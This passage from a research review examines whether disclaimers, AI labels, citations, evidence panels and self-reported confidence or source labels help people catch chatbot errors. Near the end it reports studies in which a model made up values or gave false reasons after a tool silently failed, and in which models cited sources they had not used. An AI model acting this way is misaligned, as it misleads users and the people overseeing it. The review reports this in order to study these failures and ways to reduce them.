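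On the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. People could follow advice partway, for example by guessing 300, reading a suggestion of 500 and settling on 400, so Bo and colleagues calculated the results with three cut-offs for what counted as following it. With the strictest, which counted only people who adopted almost exactly the suggested number, the disclaimer raised the rejection of bad advice from 68 to 79 percent. But people also seemed to adopt good suggestions less often, and the change in the ratio could have been chance.

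Leaving out the last step of the jar calculation had a larger effect. When any move towards the suggestion counted as following it, people rejected 43 percent of bad advice, compared with 15 percent for the plain version. But they also followed less of the good advice, 67 percent compared with 91 percent. Some probably didn't think the sum was worth doing. Those who did the sum took much longer, whereas the disclaimer added almost no time.

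### Why highlighting uncertain words did not help much

Highlighting looks like the most promising of the three for a mixed interface, because it marks particular words and leaves the rest plain. Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37 percent, and pink if the probability was between about 37 and 61 percent. They explained the colours on every page with advice.

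These probabilities apply to individual words, but readers need to know whether claims are reliable. A model that splits probability between "overcast" and "grey" gives each word a low probability, even if nearly all the probability is on cloudy weather. It can also give a high probability to every word of a false sentence. A reader who takes red to mean "probably wrong" will therefore check some harmless words and miss some errors.

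People who saw the highlighting rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the plain version did, and said it made them less confident. In the jar task, they fully adopted good suggestions 30 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people who saw the plain version. Bo and colleagues suggest that the red and pink may have created too much doubt, and that highlighting very likely words in green might offset that.

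People also couldn't rely on their confidence to spot their mistakes. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. Among the individual groups, only the highlighting group clearly showed this pattern. The disclaimer did somewhat better, since people who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was bad.

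### Warnings about medical advice

Bo and colleagues' disclaimer asked readers to do something, whereas many chatbots only state that they can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomised trial of that kind of warning in clinical decision-making and concluded that it fails. A doctor who already knows that chatbots make mistakes learns nothing about the answer on the screen from such a warning.

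The evidence on patients is weaker. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 invented chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The design can't show why, because the conversations also differed in accuracy and tone, the disclaimers were worded differently, and the order was not randomised. The survey gives better evidence of how often people miss errors. Between 11 and 36 percent of participants, depending on the conversation, agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate.

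Denecke and Gabarron recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. Asking people whether a warning influenced them is even less reliable. In a small survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a paragraph. The average rating was 3.12 out of 5 when the paragraph had no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when it had one, depending on the disclaimer's position. A company that relied on such ratings could therefore credit its warning with an influence it didn't have.

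Watching what people do avoids this problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study that logged how 77 people used a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. The people who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip reading the task first, and accept false statements even after hesitating over them. A support desk could log the same behaviour, for instance by counting how often staff send drafted replies unchanged.

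### How much an AI label lowers belief

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested an AI label on 3,861 British adults selected at random from postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

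The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about the same as if one reader in six had rated it one point lower and the others hadn't changed their ratings. The label also slightly reduced readers' interest in learning more about the policy. It didn't change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

Half of the participants first read a short introduction to generative AI, and for them the label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less. Wang and colleagues had expected the introduction to make the label more damaging. They suggest that it made AI writing seem more normal. They ran the study in mid-2024, when 53 percent of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. More than a billion people now use AI, so the same label may well have a smaller effect today.

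A label's effect also depends on what readers assume it means. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered news headlines' perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share them by an average of 2.66 percentage points. The label "False" lowered them by 9.33 points.

To find out why, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant AI had improved the clarity and style of the text, others that AI had written a first draft, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered belief only when participants got the last definition or no definition. Without an explanation, readers seem to assume that AI did everything unsupervised.

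On the order page, a bare "AI-generated" label could lead a customer to think the model made up the dispatch date. "AI wrote this summary from your order record" would describe the model's role better. Altay and Gilardi's result suggests this wording would also cause less needless doubt, although they tested definitions given in advance, not wording on the label.

### Do labels lower belief in true and false content alike?

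Altay and Gilardi showed participants headlines for eight true and eight false stories, either the original or one written by ChatGPT. The AI label lowered ratings whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or AI had written it. The label acted like a warning that reduces reliance on both good and bad content without helping people tell them apart.

This becomes a problem when a company uses the label as protection against errors. If a shop knows that a chatbot's refund rule is wrong, labelling the rule "AI-generated" will reduce belief in it only slightly, by about as much as it would for a correct summary. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false content as false.

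In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight short health posts in the style of the social network Weibo. ChatGPT had written all the posts, four of them accurate and four based on known rumours. Some carried a red line at the top stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and, worryingly, raised the credibility of the false ones.

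Lin and Zhang think readers may associate machines with objectivity, which would help a false claim that sounds factual, and with coldness, which would hurt a careful explanation. They also point to more favourable attitudes towards AI in China. The experiment didn't test either explanation. It used only four false posts, and the researchers chose ones that readers in an earlier test found hard to believe, so the result may not hold for convincing errors. Among people with strongly negative views of AI, the label hurt accurate posts more and, on one of the two topics, boosted false ones less.

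Altay and Gilardi found different effects of labels on false content than Lin and Zhang did. But in both experiments, as in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' test with images, labels made people doubt some things that were true. When most of the labelled text on a screen is correct, this will be the most common effect on readers.

### Labels, persuasion and action

People can think less of a text and still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They asked again after participants had read a message in favour of the policy. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was "an expert AI model", told others that it was a human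 policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference, adding an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.73 to a gain of 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Of the participants told that AI had written the message, 94.6 percent believed the label, so the result isn't explained by people missing it.

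Older participants were an exception, reacting more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Across the whole sample, the label also did not change ratings of accuracy or willingness to share, which conflicts with what Wang and colleagues and Altay and Gilardi found. The word "expert" may explain the difference, since "an expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation. Few companies would describe a support chatbot that way on a warning label, so the neutral wording in the British study is a better guide to how readers would judge the text.

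The wider literature is similarly mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named AI as the author. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. Opinions of the author seem to change more easily than decisions about the content.

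Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, came closer to measuring an action. They showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label, and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter. Average demand hardly differed between the versions. But people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. Many participants also misremembered where the image came from, which helps explain why labels had little effect even though beliefs about the image seemed to matter.

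Publishers may still see a drawback in labelling. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms apply labels, cites research in which people engaged less with labelled posts, and notes that this could discourage disclosure. A shop risks less engagement by labelling, since a customer with a late parcel will read the answer whether or not it is labelled.

### How often models add medical disclaimers

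Disclaimers can only affect people who see them, and newer models rarely added them to medical answers in a test by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. In spring 2025, they put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 release to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

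The starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimers were concentrated in answers about mental health. It added them to 80.7 percent of those answers but to only 0.3 percent of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can be just as dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models about medical images, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second figure doesn't match the results for individual models in the same paper. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8 percent of its answers about chest X-rays and to roughly a quarter of those about mammograms and skin images. The average across the four 2025 models and three kinds of image is about 10 percent, nearly all of it from Gemini.

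The number of answers with disclaimers depends heavily on what qualifies as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues included such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). They sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97 percent of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. The models also gave more urgent advice for more urgent symptoms.

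Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis and colleagues found that 89 percent of its answers told the patient to see a professional, in some cases urgently. The questions differed, since Reis and colleagues used only descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms, but their different definitions of a disclaimer probably account for most of the gap. For a patient with chest pain, "go to the emergency department now" is far more useful than "I am not a doctor".

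Other counts vary even more. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a fairly strict definition and found disclaimers in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues had found them in at most 11.7 percent of the same model's answers about mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on back pain and found that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a disclaimer to all 25 answers to written questions but to none of the five about images. Five answers are too few for a reliable rate, but a patient who uploads a scan probably needs the warning at least as much as one who types a question.

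All of this variation comes from relying on the model to generate the disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues and Reis and colleagues tested the models through programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps, which can show a fixed warning below every chat. An organisation that has to show a disclaimer, as Californian clinics often must, should have its application add the text, for the same reason it should insert a dispatch date.

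Displaying a warning doesn't ensure that people see it in time. Google has said that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when to seek expert advice. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the company did not deny that the disclaimer was missing when users first saw medical advice, or that it appeared below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Someone who found an answer at the top would have had little reason to read that far.

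### What happens after weeks of use

The experiments described here were short, and most participants saw a disclaimer or label between one and a few dozen times. No published trial appears to have followed people through weeks of ordinary work with a chatbot disclaimer or an AI label on text. The closest is a classroom study, cited by Bo and colleagues, in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance from a model.

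Bo and colleagues doubt that their disclaimer would keep working in long-term use, because people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unnecessary. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users and in short or occasional interactions. A customer who opens the parcel chat twice a year fits that description. An employee who sees the same notice above every drafted reply will probably behave more like the students in the app-store experiment, who rejected fewer risky apps as the weeks passed.

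Bo and colleagues suggest varying how a disclaimer appears in the conversation, or showing it only when errors are especially likely. The second idea would make the warning informative again, but it would require a way to predict which answers are likely to be wrong.

A large support desk could run the missing trial. It could show the notice to a randomly chosen half of its staff and keep a sample of drafted replies whose errors a supervisor had already identified. In the first week and again in the eighth, the desk would compare how often each group corrected those errors and how often it wasted time checking dates that ordinary software had copied from the record.

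## Do links to sources help people catch errors?

A link gives readers something to check an answer against, which a notice such as "Verify before use" does not. A customer who doubts the $187.40 total in the parcel chat can follow the links to three order records and redo the sum.

A link to a source helps people catch an error only if someone opens it and notices that the source contradicts the answer or doesn't support it. But a link can make an answer look well supported even to people who never open it, and readers who find it reassuring have less reason to check. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt an answer that linked to the airline's correct policy, and Moffatt still relied on the answer.

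### How citations affect trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numerals. For some people, software found the citations post hoc by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. For others, it picked random pages from those it had found for earlier participants' questions.

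Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The small difference between one and five could easily be chance.

There is only thin evidence for the abstract's claim that even random citations raised trust. After allowing for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues don't report testing whether the 0.13 differs from zero. Their one direct comparison covers only answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, so all the differences look more certain than they are.

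It is also unclear why relevant citations did better than random ones. The two looked identical until someone moved the mouse over a numeral to see the web address, and people did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. So the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a numeral as checking, and people gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They interpret this as people being more likely to check answers they already doubt. But people could check before giving their rating, so an odd-looking address may have lowered it. An experiment could test whether seeing the source lowers trust by displaying it automatically for a random half of the answers.

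The measure of checking is also imprecise. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. Five numerals may have made people more curious, but the mouse is also more likely to pass over one of them by accident. And people can tell from a web address that a source is about the wrong subject, but seldom whether it supports the answer.

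### Links beside right and wrong answers

Higher trust is good if the answers are right, but Ding and colleagues did not analyse whether they were. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) controlled whether the answers were right. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, people saw an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, then gave their own. Theta was wrong half the time, which the researchers didn't mention. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

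| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When nothing was added to Theta's answers, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in an earlier test got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

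Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Most of the disclaimers and AI labels in the previous section failed to do this. The improvement was modest, though, and more than two thirds of the people who had links still gave Theta's wrong answer.

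Whether links work better without an explanation depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right 50 percent of the time, and people got 52.6 percent of questions right with links alone and 51.5 percent with links and an explanation. If Theta had been right 95 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 71.3 and 77.1 percent. On the same assumption, adding the explanation leads to more right answers once the system is right more than about 57 percent of the time. People would probably treat a more accurate system differently, so these estimates are only a rough guide. Where a missed error can kill someone, as with a drug dose, links alone may still be better.

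Kim and colleagues' results fit Ding and colleagues' finding that citations raise trust. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though fewer people followed Theta. Links can reassure most readers and still lead a few to the right answer, but only if the sources contain it. The random pages in Ding and colleagues' experiment would hardly ever have contained it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted its answer.

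Twenty-nine people also wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no links, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". In the parcel chat, this habit would help customers with the refund remark, but it could also lead them to reject a correct line that had no link.

Some errors were visible without opening a link. In one wrong answer, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the difference is a reason to put the stored value next to the model's sentence, where readers can see a mismatch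 without clicking.

### How often people open a source, and what they find

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, 74 opened links for one to three questions, and 45 opened them for all four questions that had them. Participants opened at least one link for 26 percent of the answers that included links.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5 percent for people without links. The researchers didn't assign people to open links, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who chooses to. Most answers from people who opened a link were still wrong. People also spent longer on questions when they opened links, averaging 2.11 minutes per question compared with 1.08 when they didn't.

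People click on sources more often when someone is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT on a video call while thinking aloud. The participants checked sources in 64 percent of the cases where ChatGPT provided them. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each successive square of a Go board, and ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted the answer at first and corrected it only after reading the sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

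None of these figures measures how often people open citations in a public AI search service. Kim and colleagues' participants had only to answer the questions, and the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. People using a search service choose their own questions and can stop reading as soon as an answer seems good enough. An employee with a queue of customers has even less time to click on sources. Kim and colleagues cite another experiment, on AI search, whose participants rarely clicked on source links.

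Opening a link helps only if it leads to a good page. Kim and colleagues found no invented sources among the links they took from the AI search engine Perplexity in summer 2024, although they could not check every statement on the pages. They also cite an earlier evaluation of popular AI search engines, in which people often found inaccurate citations and statements that the sources didn't support. Search products have changed a lot since that evaluation, so it is a poor guide to their current error rate. Several links that ChatGPT gave people on the video calls didn't open or led to irrelevant pages.

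A source can also cause the error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta's wrong answers appeared alongside accurate pages. But in ordinary use, a model may give a wrong refund period because it read an outdated policy page, and a customer who opens the link will find the same wrong period.

### What should readers see after they click?

A reader given a link to a 20-page document has to do a lot of searching. Software can shorten the search by showing only the relevant passages, or by having a model explain how the evidence supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared these options with showing the whole document.

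In one study, 162 people judged 15 pieces of information that AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent were wrong, because the researchers had replaced the right answers with plausible false ones, such as giving Alberta as the location of a study done in Scotland. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that shared the most important words with the answer, and a third saw an explanation from a second model.

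| What people could open | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 40% |

The last column is a calculation from the two before it. If 30 percent of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accept is:

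```
(answers accepted − judgements correct + 0.30) / 0.60
```

For the group that saw explanations, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.60, so people caught only about 40 percent of the errors. Irons and colleagues confirmed in their own analysis that this group was significantly worse at judging wrong answers than the other two.

This problem does not show up in the share of correct judgements, which did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, and most answers were right. A company that looked only at speed and overall accuracy would probably choose the explanations. This is why the reliance measures in the previous section count right and wrong advice separately.

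The experiment may overstate the harm explanations do. The researchers told participants that a different AI would "check the answer", but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Participants therefore had good reason to treat the explanation as an independent verdict. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present the case for and against an answer.

By the same kind of calculation, people with short passages also rejected more of the right answers, about 16 percent compared with 9 percent for people with the full article. Three passages may not contain everything needed to confirm a list or a summary, and people seem to have rejected what they couldn't confirm. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the evidence, so the figures describe only people who used it, whereas many people would leave it closed in everyday use.

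### Linking a summary to a single sentence

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that lets a doctor click any sentence of an AI-written patient summary. The tool then opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the best-matching sentence and highlights it.

To find the match, a model converts every sentence into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then compares the vector of the summary sentence, *a*, with the vector of each sentence in the note, *b*, by *cosine similarity*:

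```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The software picks the sentence with the highest score. It classifies the summary sentence as verified if that score is at least 0.70 and unverified if not, but the doctor can click on the summary sentence either way.

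Parambath and colleagues chose the 0.70 cutoff by having clinicians review matches during development. They did not formally validate the cutoff, so nobody knows how many false statements score above it or how many true ones score below it.

A high score means two sentences are similar, not that one proves the other. Suppose the note gives a patient's potassium as 5.9 and the summary gives it as 3.9. The sentences differ by one digit and could easily score above 0.70, so the software would class a dangerous error as verified. A doctor who clicked would see the 5.9 and might notice the difference. The tool also highlights only one sentence in the note, even when the summary sentence combines several. A doctor may then find support for part of a statement and assume the note supports the rest.

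The 46 clinicians who tried the tool, some of them medical students, rated it highly, with an average usability score of 86.25 out of 100. They used it on two invented patient charts in half-hour video sessions between November 2023 and January 2024. One said that clicking on a sentence made it "much easier to trust the summary".

That comment is about trust, and the study can't show whether the trust was justified. Parambath and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the clinicians found, how accurately they checked or how long checking took, and they didn't compare the tool with another way of reading the notes. A convenient link doesn't necessarily reveal more errors. SymGen's hover text, for example, made checking faster without helping people find more mistakes.

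The clinicians liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or surprising. This saves time, but a wrong dose that looks normal wouldn't surprise them, so they might not check it. A tool could instead point out which statements are doubtful.

### Pointing readers to doubtful claims

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for summaries of many documents. A model splits each summary sentence into separate claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. The tool colours each claim by its label and links it to the relevant passages. In one example, a summary describes Hurricane Harvey as a Category 5 storm when it reached Texas. The tool marks the claim as contradicted and highlights two sentences in a source that put the storm in Category 4.

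Eighteen people used the tool to answer ten questions about each of three summaries, each with 60 news articles. They saw the articles once as a plain list and once in each of two map-like layouts. Their average score was 6.33 out of 10 with the list and 8.61 with either map. The map that followed the order of the summary also reduced the average time from 12.25 to 8.24 minutes.

The gains were clearest on questions about which topics the articles covered and which articles mattered most. The layout had no significant overall effect when people had to find a contradicted or unsupported claim. The tool had already coloured those claims in every version, which may have left little for a better layout to add. For the same reason, the study doesn't show whether the colours and links themselves help people catch errors. It shows that people with dozens of possible sources need help finding the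 right one, which matters more for a long patient history than for an order page with three records.

A study of another tool, *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to comparing detailed evidence with ordinary citations. The researchers asked 26 NASA scientists and engineers to improve two texts that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Participants could question a chatbot while they worked. In one version, clicking on a sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the matching text from a paper. In the other, PaperTrail divided the answer into claims and matched them with claims and evidence from the papers. It also listed, on red cards, relevant claims that the answer had left out.

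People trusted the same model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations, rating it an average of 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22. But they edited its drafts about as much with either version. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could easily be chance. People were also about equally confident in their work.

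Lack of time probably explains much of this. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the chatbot took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. Over half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote that it made them depend more on the AI. PaperTrail also scored lower for usability, and one participant found it cluttered on a small laptop.

The amount of editing is a crude measure of whether people caught errors. Correcting a crew size from 36 to 63 would barely change the score, while rewriting a correct paragraph in a different style would change it a lot. Some participants may therefore have fixed important mistakes with little effect on their scores. Still, the result suggests that support staff with 20 seconds for each reply may become more suspicious of the model's draft when they see a screen full of evidence, but send it anyway.

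### Showing a verdict in place of the evidence

An interface can check claims for readers and show them the result. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel that counts how many of a text's claims have support, such as "Claims 5 / 5", and lists some of the sources. In the study, 81 people each read three short texts, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated how factual each text was from 0 to 10. Some texts were true and others were made up, such as a history of silk under a Chinese dynasty that never existed. Each person saw one text with no mark, one with an AI label and one with the panel.

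| Mark on the text | False texts | True texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a mark, people couldn't tell true texts from false ones. The panel made by far the largest difference, but the researchers had set it by hand to give the right verdict every time. The experiment therefore shows that people believe such a panel, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an upper limit on what the panel could achieve. Also, not every text was paired with every mark. The only false text shown with the panel was the one about matcha, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

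The automatic version of the panel was much less reliable. It divides a text into claims, searches the web for each one and examines the top three results. A result counts for more if it comes from a reputable site and contains the claim's key names. The software cubes the share of names that match, so a page with half of them gets an eighth of the full weight. It also has the model answer the same question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict each other.

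Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had judged false. In a random pair of one true and one false answer, the score ranked the true one higher 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using web evidence alone gave 47 percent, partly because popular misconceptions appear on many websites. Comparing the model's five answers worked somewhat better, at 60 percent, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. The whole process took 17 to 26 seconds on average, which is too slow for an ordinary chat.

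The experiment did not include a wrong panel, but readers would often see one if a company used the automatic version today. People who rated true texts 8.08 because of a "5 / 5" might well give a similar rating to a false text that also had a "5 / 5".

In the parcel chat, an application could reliably check the dispatch date and the total, but not the other two lines. If the panel displayed "2 / 4 verified" above the whole chat, the customer wouldn't know which lines to doubt, so the application would have to put each result beside the line it had checked.

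## Can a model or agent label its own uncertain claims correctly?

The application can't check the storm and refund lines in the parcel chat against the order system. The model could instead label these claims itself, with either a source, such as "from the order record", or a confidence level, such as "80 percent sure".

Source labels and confidence labels need different evidence. A source label describes something that has already happened, such as whether the application fetched a dispatch date, and can be checked in the application's logs. A confidence label is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, which can't be looked up in any log.

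### Why source labels should come from logs

If a developer asks the model where the dispatch date came from, the model generates its reply the same way it generated the original answer, and it has no access to the logs unless the application supplies them. The answer's wording isn't reliable evidence of the source either. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when a retrieved document repeats something the model learned in training, an answer read from the document can look the same as one recalled from training.

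Models seem to keep some trace of where an answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) found that adjusting values a model had stored while processing a question and its answer could change whether it attributed the answer to the document or to its own knowledge. But such traces may not last through a long chat. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether fairly small open models could tell their own output from outside material. The models were almost always right when asked immediately, but after a delay in the conversation they recognised outside material better than their own.

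Citations written by a model have the same weakness. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that on questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven named a source the model had not used. The model had written its answer first and then cited a passage that looked similar enough. Three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers did no better.

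An application with complete logs doesn't have to rely on any of this. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the application makes every tool call itself and saves a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as names and dates. The application signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one. The model tags each claim in its answer with a type and a receipt number, and software compares the claim with the receipt. Three of the types are close to copied, inferred and unsourced, and another covers claims that a search found nothing.

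Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios, 1,200 of them with planted errors. The system caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3 percent of false "nothing found" claims and 87.6 percent of wrong counts. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Errors in ordinary use may be harder to match with a receipt than planted ones.

The system still relies on the model to supply the tags, and models left them out of roughly 8 to 15 percent of answers. When the tags are missing, the system treats the whole answer as unsourced, which is safe but would remove the label from a correct dispatch date. For an inference, the software can check only that the underlying facts exist, so the remark about the storm would pass even if the storm hadn't caused the delay.

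*Actions with Receipts* (2026) also records which version of a source the agent read and what the agent had done up to that point. This matters if a warehouse worker corrects the dispatch date after the agent has read it.

A log can also record a call as successful when it returned nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and made the tool fail every time. When the tool reported an error, the model never misled the user. When the tool reported "ok" but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, the model misled the user in 45.3 percent of cases. It made up a value, presented the placeholder as the answer, or gave a false reason for not answering.

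The rate across all eight kinds of failure was 14.1 percent. It fell to 0.87 percent when Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. This change is easy to make, but on an order page the application can check directly that the date field contains a date.

### Calibration and faithfulness

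Confidence labels are well *calibrated* if claims labelled "90 percent sure" turn out to be true 90 percent of the time. Suppose a model labels ten claims "90 percent sure" and seven are true. It labels another ten "60 percent sure" and six are true. The gap is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the average gap is 10 points. Researchers call this average the *expected calibration error*, and weight each group by its size:

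```
error = sum of (claims in group / all claims) × |share true − confidence|
      = 10/20 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 10/20 × |0.60 − 0.60|
      = 0.10
```

A real test needs far more than 20 claims. About 7 percent of the time, even a perfectly calibrated model would get three or more of its ten "90 percent" claims wrong.

Well-calibrated labels aren't always useful. In the example, 13 of the 20 claims are true, so a model that labelled every claim "65 percent sure" would have no calibration error, but readers couldn't tell which claims to check. Researchers also measure how often a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, as they did for the claim-checking panel. The labels in the example score about 55 percent on this measure, counting ties as half, which is barely better than guessing.

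*Faithfulness* means that the wording matches the model's own internal uncertainty, whatever the facts are. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define it as:

```
faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|
```

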